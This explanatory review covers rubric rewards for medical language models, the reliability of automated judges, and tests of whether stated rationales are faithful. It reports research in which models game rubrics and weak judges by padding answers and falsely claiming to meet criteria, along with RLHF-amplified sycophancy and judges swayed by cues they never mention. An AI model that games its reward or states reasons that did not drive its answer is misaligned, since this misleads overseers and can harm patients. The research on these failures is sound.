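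One experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to cite its sources, by copying short phrases from its answers into other documents and asking the questions again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of a document adds no information, so the model should not cite the document for it. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was on the right topic but hadn't been cited before. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. It doesn't prove that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, since the added phrase may have influenced the new answer.

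A neurologist could confirm that a guideline supports the teacher's diagnosis, but an experimenter would have to change either the guideline or the family doctor's letter to learn which one the model used. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which irrelevant text replaces the evidence a model has retrieved. A model trained only on whether its answers were right lost 5.2 percentage points, so it apparently made little use of the evidence. A model whose training also rewarded faithfulness to the evidence lost 16.6 points, falling from 75.1% to 58.5%. These are averages, so they don't show which individual answers depended on the evidence. A model that relies on what it retrieves will also make more mistakes when the search returns poor evidence.

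## Experiments that train on clinicians' preferences through rubrics

Clinicians' preferences are the usual standard for questions that guidelines don't settle. A dementia guideline, for example, lists the findings that support a diagnosis, but it doesn't settle how much to tell a worried family or when a model should send the reader to hospital instead of explaining further. Several research groups have turned clinicians' preferences into rubrics and used the rubrics as the reward in training.

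### From a test to a reward

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, established rubrics as a way of testing medical models. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries took part, and that 1,000 of the more difficult conversations form HealthBench Hard. GPT-4.1 grades the models' responses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

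Later that year, *Rubrics as Rewards* used the rubric score as the reward in GRPO. It compared two scoring methods, one of which adds up the weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this method as the standard formulation.

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, convert the total into a reward between 0 and 1. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

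$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

and a negative result counts as 0. The retired teacher's rubric has positive weights of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 17, and a pitfall of −2 for treating APOE4 as proof of Alzheimer's disease. Suppose the model writes answers A and B and two more:

| Answer | Weights earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from the gene, prepares the family | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
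| B: the neurologist's choice | 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 16 | 0.94 |
| C: meets every positive criterion, then adds that APOE4 proves she has Alzheimer's disease | 17 − 2 = 15 | 0.88 |
| D: names mild cognitive impairment, points to her independence, and stops | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0.47 |

The average is 0.57, so GRPO makes B and C more likely and A and D less likely. But C contradicts itself on the diagnosis, while everything in D is true. With these weights, the false claim about the gene lowers the score by 0.12, and leaving out the search for treatable causes lowers it by 0.29. Whoever sets the weights decides, perhaps without noticing, how much such faults count relative to each other.

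### Seven thousand choices by physicians

Lyu and colleagues built the largest set of physician-checked rubrics among these experiments. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical questions from 103,575 in public datasets where ordinary users had compared two models' answers. Three physicians independently re-judged each pair of answers, and the majority's choice became the clinicians' preference.

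GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics, and two physicians checked each one. They agreed on a final version in the first round of revision for 75.3% of the rubrics, in the second for 15.4%, and in the third for the remaining 9.3%.

The work involved 111 physicians, mostly from surgery, internal medicine and a range of smaller specialties. It took 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80 at $24 an hour, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per pair. Those 5.4 minutes had to cover both physicians' work on the rubric, and may also include the three original judgements. Many of the reviews must have been quick, and physicians may sometimes have agreed in the first round only because a fluent draft is easy to approve.

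### What moderate agreement means

All three physicians preferred the same answer in 55.2% of the pairs, and they split two to one on the rest. Two physicians picked at random would agree about 70% of the time, since they always agree on a unanimous pair and agree a third of the time on a split one. Physicians agreed with the original users 60% to 64% of the time. So physicians share some preferences that lay users don't, but the difference is only about 6 to 10 percentage points, which is smaller than the term "expert preference" suggests.

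Lyu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa and a version of it for three annotators. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected from chance alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.47 for the three physicians together, and a widely used scale counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. (If the only options were A and B, chance agreement would be at least 50%, and 70% agreement would give a kappa of no more than about 0.40. The physicians may have had a third option, such as a tie.)

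For training, this means that some verdicts depend on which three physicians judged the pair. If there are only two options and every panel is drawn at random from the same pool of physicians, the 55.2% figure implies that a new panel of three would reverse between 16% and 30% of the verdicts, or roughly 1,100 to 2,100 of the 7,034. The low figure applies if all pairs are equally contentious, with 82% of physicians preferring the same option in each. The high figure applies if physicians all agree on 40% of the pairs and are evenly split on the rest.

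Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness, but some of it must reflect different ideas of a good answer. A physician who thinks families need preparing might reasonably prefer answer A's tone to B's brevity. If the other two choose B, GPT-5.1 drafts a rubric to justify B, and the dissenting view appears in it as a minor item at best. The finished rubric looks as authoritative as one from a unanimous pair. The two physicians who approve it have agreed that its items are sensible, which is easier than agreeing on which answer is better. Lyu and colleagues trained on both unanimous and split pairs and don't report whether leaving out the split ones would have helped.

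### From rubrics to principles

Even at two dollars each, rubrics for every possible question would be expensive, so Lyu and colleagues looked for patterns in the ones they had. They worked with physicians to develop categories for a question's urgency (three levels), its uncertainty (three kinds), the user's expertise (lay or professional) and the task (21 types). Within each category, a program grouped similar rubric items, about 60 at a time, and GPT-5.1 condensed each group into one sentence. After up to three rounds, physicians edited the results into 119 principles.

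If the retired teacher's daughter asked a chatbot whether her mother's forgetfulness could be dementia, GPT-5.1 might classify the question as not urgent, asked by a layperson, and impossible to settle without an examination. One principle for questions that need an examination is to state the limits of remote advice, avoid a definitive diagnosis, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more. GPT-5.1 could turn this into the rubric item "Recommends an in-person memory assessment". A question matched 22.9 principles on average, and GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions without further work by physicians.

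The published principles mostly concern safety and communication. None of them would require GPT-5.1 to check whether an answer interprets a score of 25 in light of sixteen years of schooling. GPT-5.1 might generate that criterion itself, but then it wouldn't come from a physician.

### What the training achieved

Before using rubrics as rewards, Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate answers written by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was given the official rubrics and wrote three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions. The Qwen3 model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the rubrics' criteria.

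They then trained the same model using GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
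| Rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, with the extra questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, the unrevised drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points that the revised rubrics gained. The physicians' revisions mattered more on the full HealthBench, where they added 4.1 points. The drafts also reflected expert input, because GPT-5.1 wrote them to fit the physicians' choices. The experiment shows that rubric rewards can work where imitation fails. But it's unclear how much of the gain depends on clinicians' preferences, because the experiment didn't test drafts written to fit the lay users' choices, or DPO on the physicians' choices alone.

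The medical reasoning scores are harder to interpret. On the same questions, the draft rubrics added nothing, the physicians' revisions added 6.9 points, and the rubrics from principles added 3.0. Lyu and colleagues say that reasoning changed little, and these gains are small next to those on HealthBench Hard, but the differences between the rubrics may still matter. The rubrics from principles may have helped less than the revisions because physicians put medical content into individual rubrics that was lost when the rubrics were condensed into principles. The safety score was 3.6 points lower with the revised rubrics than with the drafts, although Lyu and colleagues credit the revisions with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

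Training usually stopped improving the model within 20 steps. If each step used 64 questions, as the settings suggest, the model was trained on only about 1,300 questions in that time, so it is puzzling that adding 16,872 more should help. But a separate experiment does support the benefit of variety. With computation fixed, scores on HealthBench Hard rose steadily as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000.

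A 30-billion-parameter model trained the same way improved from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. It scored higher than the much larger DeepSeek R1 (15.1%) and slightly higher than o3 (31.6%), but lower than Baichuan-M2, a medical model of similar size (34.7%), and well below the 46.2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 with thinking.

The principles also drive Lyu and colleagues' revision tool, which needs no training. With it, scores on HealthBench Hard rose for all the models they tried, then levelled off after a few rounds. (They give the size of the gains only in a chart.)

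A result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) may explain why this works. When given the exact grading criteria in its prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model with no rubric training earned 75% of the available score on medical questions. Rubric training never brought the model near that score without the criteria in the prompt. The model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, but couldn't predict those requirements. Lyu and colleagues' tool can only predict the criteria from its principles, so it should help less.

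### Rubrics based on what happened next

Nagar and colleagues wanted the reward to reflect what happened to the patient as well as how well an answer reads. They took hospital admissions from a public database, cut each record at a random point, and gave the model only the part before the cut. Another model, which had the whole record, wrote a question about the next decision, a reference answer based on what the care team did, and a rubric with weights from −10 to 10. For example, if a patient on the antibiotic vancomycin has failing kidneys, the question might be whether to change the dose, and the rest of the record contains the doctors' decision.

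Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, to avoid rewarding bad care. This filter is rough because patients often recover despite a poor decision. The rubrics therefore probably also reward some of the hospital's habits.

GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rubric score from 75.3% to 78.0%, about the same as GPT-5's 77.8%. Blending the trained weights with the original ones raised it to 84.9%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the reference answers failed here too, lowering the score to 52.4%. However, the same automated judge scored this test and set the training reward, so a comparison by clinicians is better evidence.

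Two orthopaedic surgeons compared answers about spine patients, and two family physicians compared answers about patients with obesity. None of them knew which model had written each answer. The table shows how often, in per cent, they preferred the rubric-trained model.

| Compared with | Surgeons, spine | Family physicians, obesity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 48.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical reasoning model | 94.2 | 82.2 |
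| The same Qwen3 model before training | 89.5 | 62.7 |

The physicians' comments largely explain the gap. The trained model's answers on the rubric test averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. The surgeons wanted every possibility listed, and one commented that "missing something is medical negligence". The family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer tests, because their resources are limited. With only two physicians per group and different patients for each group, it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from their specialties, the kinds of case, or the individual physicians. Whatever the cause, a single reward for "clinicians' preferences" would have to favour one pair or compromise between them.

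The physicians also reported errors that remained after training with the rubrics. The model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning what the patient was already taking, which is dangerous with opioids, and it gave too little weight to old age.

They were more positive about the rubrics themselves. The surgeons judged 83% of the criteria relevant, and the family physicians 94%. When the physicians graded answers against the criteria, the automated judge agreed with 77% of their verdicts, for a kappa of 0.42. Nagar and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but on the scale they cite it is moderate. (An automated judge can also reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons.)

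### Gaming the rubric and the judge

A model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers. It may learn to write things the judge wrongly credits, or it may satisfy every rubric item while getting worse in ways that no item covers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for both problems by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers.

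Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three other models rejected.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training | 83% | 92% |
| New credits that all three models rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at its best | 29.3% (step 200) | 31.9% (step 350) |
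| HealthBench score at the end | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the answers had started to get worse, so the reward alone didn't show when to stop training. The judges made three main kinds of mistakes, about equally often: they gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted text on roughly the right topic. For the retired teacher, a judge might credit the phrase "considers her education and daily functioning" as if it interpreted her score of 25 and the fact that she runs her own household.

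A strong judge helps a lot with this problem but much less with gaps in the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models compare answers using the rubric, they chose the answer from the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

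The rubrics in this experiment give 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and no item has a negative weight, so adding material is nearly always worth trying, as with answer C. Physicians' rubrics for HealthBench are better balanced, but they still give 76% of their weight to content that should be present. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write all items in "positive, additive form", so their rubrics probably have the same weakness.

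The 78.4% figure warrants some caution. The judges in the comparison without rubrics were language models, not clinicians. They were instructed to look especially for false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors, which is sensible in medicine but puts a model that has learned to write long lists at a disadvantage. Each configuration was also trained only once.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder form of gaming. As training went on, a model more often claimed that its answer satisfied the rubric, even when it left out the explanation the rubric required. Late in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of the questions, so the rubric score couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones on those questions.

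HealthBench has a related problem with length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and it corrects the scores for length. The correction subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. An answer of 8,300 characters, the average for Nagar and colleagues' model on their own test, would lose about 38 points. Lyu and colleagues' scores have no such correction, so part of their gain may come from longer answers.

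Length may also explain why GPT-6 Astra scored lower on HealthBench Hard than GPT-5 with thinking, despite being far more capable. GPT-5 with thinking scored 46.2% in 2025, while GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% before the correction, with answers averaging about 1,700 characters. Changes in how OpenAI runs the test could also have contributed.

OpenAI considers HealthBench close to a noise ceiling for the leading models, meaning that the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks that clinicians bring to a model. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the corrected score on HealthBench Professional rose from 51.8 to 64.7, while the score on HealthBench rose only from 56.5 to 58.3.

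The best evidence against the objection is the clinicians' blinded comparison. If rubric training mainly taught models to please a judge, physicians should have preferred the Qwen3 model as it was before training, as the language models did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Instead, both pairs of physicians preferred the trained version. Nagar and colleagues' rubrics did include negative weights and were tied to what happened to the patient, which may have made them harder to game. (Preference isn't proof of accuracy, since specialists sometimes prefer the less accurate of two models.)

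Some weaker evidence supports Lyu and colleagues' training. The training also improved their models' answers to general, non-medical questions, which would be surprising if the models had only learned a medical checklist, although automated judges scored that test too. They also stopped training within about 20 steps, whereas the decline with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge began after 200. But no clinicians compared the models' answers from before and after training, so it is unknown how much the training would benefit patients.

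Gaming seems to be a matter of degree. It gets worse with a weak judge, long training and rubrics that only reward what an answer includes, all of which can be changed. Whether a very long answer is a symptom of gaming depends partly on the reader, since the surgeons would have called it thorough.

### Ways to make gaming harder

Several remedies change how the scores are combined. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score fall systematically while the total rises. They therefore compare answers separately on each dimension of quality, so that a gain in one doesn't simply cancel a loss in another. They report more stable improvement in medicine, science and chat.

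In *RGPO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a model writes five chains of reasoning for each medical question, and automated judges rate their coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy. (The method was earlier called RPRO and is unrelated to Phan and colleagues' RGPO.) RGPO multiplies the ratings instead of adding them. If neither of two chains is redundant, one with full coverage but an accuracy of 0.3 gets 0.30, and one rated 0.6 for both coverage and accuracy gets 0.36. Averaging would rank the less accurate chain higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. RGPO then ranks the four best chains, and training shifts probability towards those at the top.

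With a 2-billion-parameter model, this method scored 42.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 38.3% for DPO with the same refinement step. On questions about biomedical research, the two were nearly equal, at 60.2% and 59.9%. No clinician ranked the reasoning, so the experiment shows a way to use rankings but provides little evidence about experts' preferences.

Other remedies change the rubric or the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *OPD Before RL* has the judge quote the passage that meets each criterion before giving credit, to catch answers that only claim to meet it. For the retired teacher, the judge would have to quote the sentence that interprets her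 score in light of her education, and a statement that the answer "takes her education into account" would earn no credit.

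## Tests of whether automated judges share the experts' reasons

A judge that scores answers against a rubric gets the experts' reasons as a list. A judge that compares two answers has usually learned from verdicts alone, so it may choose the same answer as a neurologist, but only because that answer is shorter. A test that only compares verdicts would miss this problem.

Whether the judge shares the experts' reasons matters once the judge sets the reward. The answering model will then produce answers unlike any in the preference data, such as a single line that only names mild cognitive impairment. A judge that scores short answers higher would favour that answer. The answering model is trained only on the score, so it learns from whatever affected the score, not from the reasons the judge writes down.

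Even a slight bias in the judge can have a large effect. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, and the judge scores these 0.2 higher for no good reason. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula for the optimal model multiplies the odds of a short answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so 88% of its answers will be short. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same mechanism for models that endorse users' false beliefs. To a first approximation, training increases this behaviour if answers that endorse false beliefs earn a higher average reward than answers that don't.

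Trained judges pick up such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as padding correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but at −0.12 with those of people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that correcting for one feature can push the model towards exploiting others that tend to occur with it. Checking the judge's reasons might catch several shortcuts at once.

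Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that explain their verdicts. The table gives percentages on three preference datasets.

| Dataset | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons among correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons among correct verdicts, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
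| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the model kept improving on separate tests, while with RRM-32B its performance collapsed. The judges also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not be the whole explanation. And "wrong" partly means "unlike Gemini's", because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for two of the datasets after seeing the verdicts, merged the human reasons for the third, and decided whether the judges' reasons matched. (When tested as a judge itself, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three.)

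### Counting shared reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges' reasons with human reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explain their preferences in writing. The comparisons cover general conversation, code, science and several languages. GPT-5 split the explanations for each comparison into separate, specific points, and the researchers kept the comparisons with three to seven points.

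The judge under test lists five reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict. Another model then scores how well each of the judge's reasons covers each human one, from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used in only one match, so a vague remark such as "B is medically sounder" can't count as several human reasons. If comparison $k$ has $m_k$ human reasons, and $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, then

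$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_k}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the allowed ways of pairing up the reasons.

Of the 19 models tested, the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly higher than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, although all five models' verdicts were about equally accurate. OpenAI's o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

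In one comparison, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotators preferred response B because A never names Tips, exceeds the length limit and uses hashtags, though they noted that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini chose B, but o3 found three of the annotators' four points and o3-mini found none. o3-mini instead praised B for its emoji, clear labels and a heading containing "Under 100 Characters", which it apparently relied on instead of counting the characters.

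The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model. The ranking of models was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people (rank correlation 0.85). However, a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give. Physicians often disagree even on the verdict, and two who agree may have noticed different faults.

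Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment". They cite work by Hubinger and colleagues and by Carlsmith, but that work is about a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own later. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was pretending, so Lai and colleagues' term, "spurious correctness", describes the problem better.

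### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO, using the human reasons as part of the reward. If the judge lists $n$ reasons and the annotators gave $m$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{n}P(r)\,h(r)\;\times\;[\text{verdict correct}]$$

Here $h(r)$ is 1 if the reason at rank $r$ matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P(r)$ is the share of the first $r$ reasons that match. The sum divided by $m$ is called average precision. The last factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

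Suppose the neurologist has four criticisms of answer A: it treats APOE4 as proof, omits the search for treatable causes, ignores the teacher's schooling and ignores her independence. A judge prefers B and gives these reasons:

| Rank | Judge's reason | Match? | $P(r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A treats a risk gene as proof | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | B is shorter | No | 1/2 |
| 3 | A doesn't look for treatable causes | Yes | 2/3 |
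| 4 | B is better organised | No | 2/4 |
| 5 | A sounds too confident | No | 2/5 |

The judge has found two of the four reasons, so its recall is 0.5. Its reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the same two matches were at ranks 4 and 5, recall would still be 0.5, but the reward would fall to (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. If the judge had chosen A, its reward would be zero. Adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers the reward, and Wang and colleagues limit the list to five only in testing, so training may encourage some padding.

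They compared this reward with one that depends only on the verdict. The benchmark results are for the larger of their two judges, which has 30 billion parameters. The last two rows are for a model trained with each version of that judge.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
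| Correct verdicts, RM-Bench | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct verdicts, JudgeBench | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Trained model's score, creative writing | – | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Trained model's score, hard prompts | – | 19.1 | 21.2 |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons less like people's. During training, it earned nearly the same reward for its verdicts as a judge trained on reasons, so it could evidently stop checking details without losing much reward. The judge trained on reasons also produced a better answering model, although the difference on hard prompts is within the margins of error.

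The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the verdict-only reward, and fell to 0.05% when the reward included reasons. Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign of more careful comparison. But they had instructed GPT-5 to keep only criticisms when it split up the annotators' explanations, so praise from the judge could hardly ever match the annotators' reasons, and the reward discouraged it. The published examples of the creative-writing lists do include praise, which may help explain why consistency there rose only 1.4 points above its starting level.

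Lai and colleagues found much the same with a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the verdict is correct and another model accepts the reasons. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, training on verdicts alone raised the rate of wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40% to 47%, while training with the stricter reward lowered it to 29%. A model trained with the stricter-reward judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. Both judges started from the same model, so this is better evidence than the comparison with RRM-32B. But the stricter reward also gives the judge some of Gemini's knowledge about the answers, which alone could improve its verdicts.

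### Checking medical answers against experts' steps

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians worked out the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled any disagreements. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether a model's rationale supports each of the physicians' steps, and the score is the share of steps supported.

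Zhou and colleagues also had medical experts score the rationales of 12 models. The table compares the experts' scores with the judge's scores when the judge had access to the expert steps and when it did not.

| | Judge with expert steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Rank correlation across the 12 models | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Range of the models' average scores | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

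Without the steps, the judge had to work out what a good rationale needed, and it gave nearly everything a high mark, while the experts' averages ran from 0.45 to 0.76. With the steps, it mostly had to check whether the rationale contained each one. The experts also counted the necessary steps in each rationale, so the high correlation shows that a cheap model can do this counting, but not that it judges medicine as they do. Some smaller judges couldn't do this counting, and gave one model's rationales between 0.70 and 0.89 when larger judges gave them about 0.54.

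Counting correct steps can also hide which step a model got wrong. In a case from Zhou and colleagues, a man develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke, and the question is which microorganism is the most likely cause. The experts reason in three steps: he has a bacterial infection, he probably caught it in hospital, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like him. Llama 3.3 got the first two steps right but then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scores 2 out of 3 despite missing the step that decides the answer.

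A model's reasoning score is a poor guide to its accuracy. MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 69%, but its reasoning score was lower, perhaps partly because it shows so little of its reasoning.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested judges that didn't have the experts' reasons. GPT-5 Mini and two 70-billion-parameter models had to decide whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important. Given one complete answer and one incomplete one, the judges would have scored the complete one higher between 49% and 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For example, the clinician criticized one answer about pregnancy for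 not warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge criticized it for not mentioning contraindications such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Both criticisms may be fair, so the mismatch doesn't prove the judge wrong. But a model trained to satisfy this judge would learn to mention contraindications rather than warn about weights.

### Listing a reason and deciding by it

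A judge could list all four of the neurologist's reasons, and so score a perfect 1 for rationale consistency, but still have based its decision on something else, as the diagnosing model did when it relied on the family doctor's letter.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six automated judges were influenced by cues they didn't mention in their reasons, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one test, one text in each pair was labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then the labels were swapped. On the factual answers, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, though GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative texts shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the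 dates in about half of their explanations of factual verdicts, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

These are older models, and the labels did not necessarily make every stated reason irrelevant. A judge might have weighed the content as it claimed and used the date to decide close cases. But readers could not have told from GPT-4o's reasons that the dates mattered.

A possible remedy is to make the judge quote its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judges pairs of near-identical summaries with false labels naming the kind of program that wrote them, then revealed the true labels. Between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed. When the judges had to quote their evidence and then score the summaries from those quotations alone, 5% to 22% changed. But this procedure also led the judges to call most pairs a tie,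 which left fewer preferences to reverse.

Training a judge on reasons doesn't ensure that its verdicts depend on them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Multiplying that reward by the correctness of the verdict removes the incentive for such contradictions. But a judge can still earn the full reward by picking the winner with a shortcut and separately writing the reasons an expert would give.

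There is some indirect evidence that judges' stated reasons are connected to how they decide. Lai and colleagues used several judges to train models, and measured how often each judge reached the correct verdict and gave reasons that matched the experts'. This share correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how well the trained models performed, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for the share of correct verdicts alone. That difference would be surprising if the stated reasons had nothing to do with the judges' decisions. But there were only a handful of judges, some of them trained on this measure, and a more capable judge may be better both at writing reasons and at judging unfamiliar answers.

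Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to matching for another reason. A rationale can differ from the expert's and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, uses no reference reasons. It scores whether the judge's claims are true, cover the important differences between the answers, and are enough to justify the verdict. For the last score, it assumes that anything the judge didn't discuss counts as strongly as possible against the verdict. Suppose medical content has a weight of 0.6 and communication 0.4, and each is scored from −1 (A is much better) to 1 (B is much better). If a judge shows only that B is much better medically, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and B still wins. If it shows only that B communicates much better, the worst case is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so its reasons don't justify choosing B.

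This tests whether the argument supports the verdict, not whether the judge used it. But Sun and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Training a judge with DeCert raised the share of pairs it got right in both orders by up to 14.8 percentage points, even though the training included no swapped pairs. DeCert also trains the judge on correct verdicts, which may account for part of the gain.

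## Tests of whether stated reasons drive a model's answers

Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's can show whether the reasons are good, but not whether the model would have answered differently without them. To test that, an experimenter has to change something, such as a patient's record, the rationale or the model's internal activity, and see whether the answer changes.

### Four conditions for a faithful rationale

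In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness down into four conditions. They say a chain of thought should identify the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describe how those factors led to it, but need not describe every internal computation.

A step in a rationale is causally relevant if it affects the model's answer. Suppose the rationale for the retired teacher says that she runs her own household. If an experimenter changes this to say that she doesn't, and the model still gives the same diagnosis, the step was irrelevant.

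Causal dependence means that the conclusion has to come from the reasoning. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely gives the sum as 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning that the prompt supplied that figure, its earlier steps may all be correct, but they didn't produce the answer.

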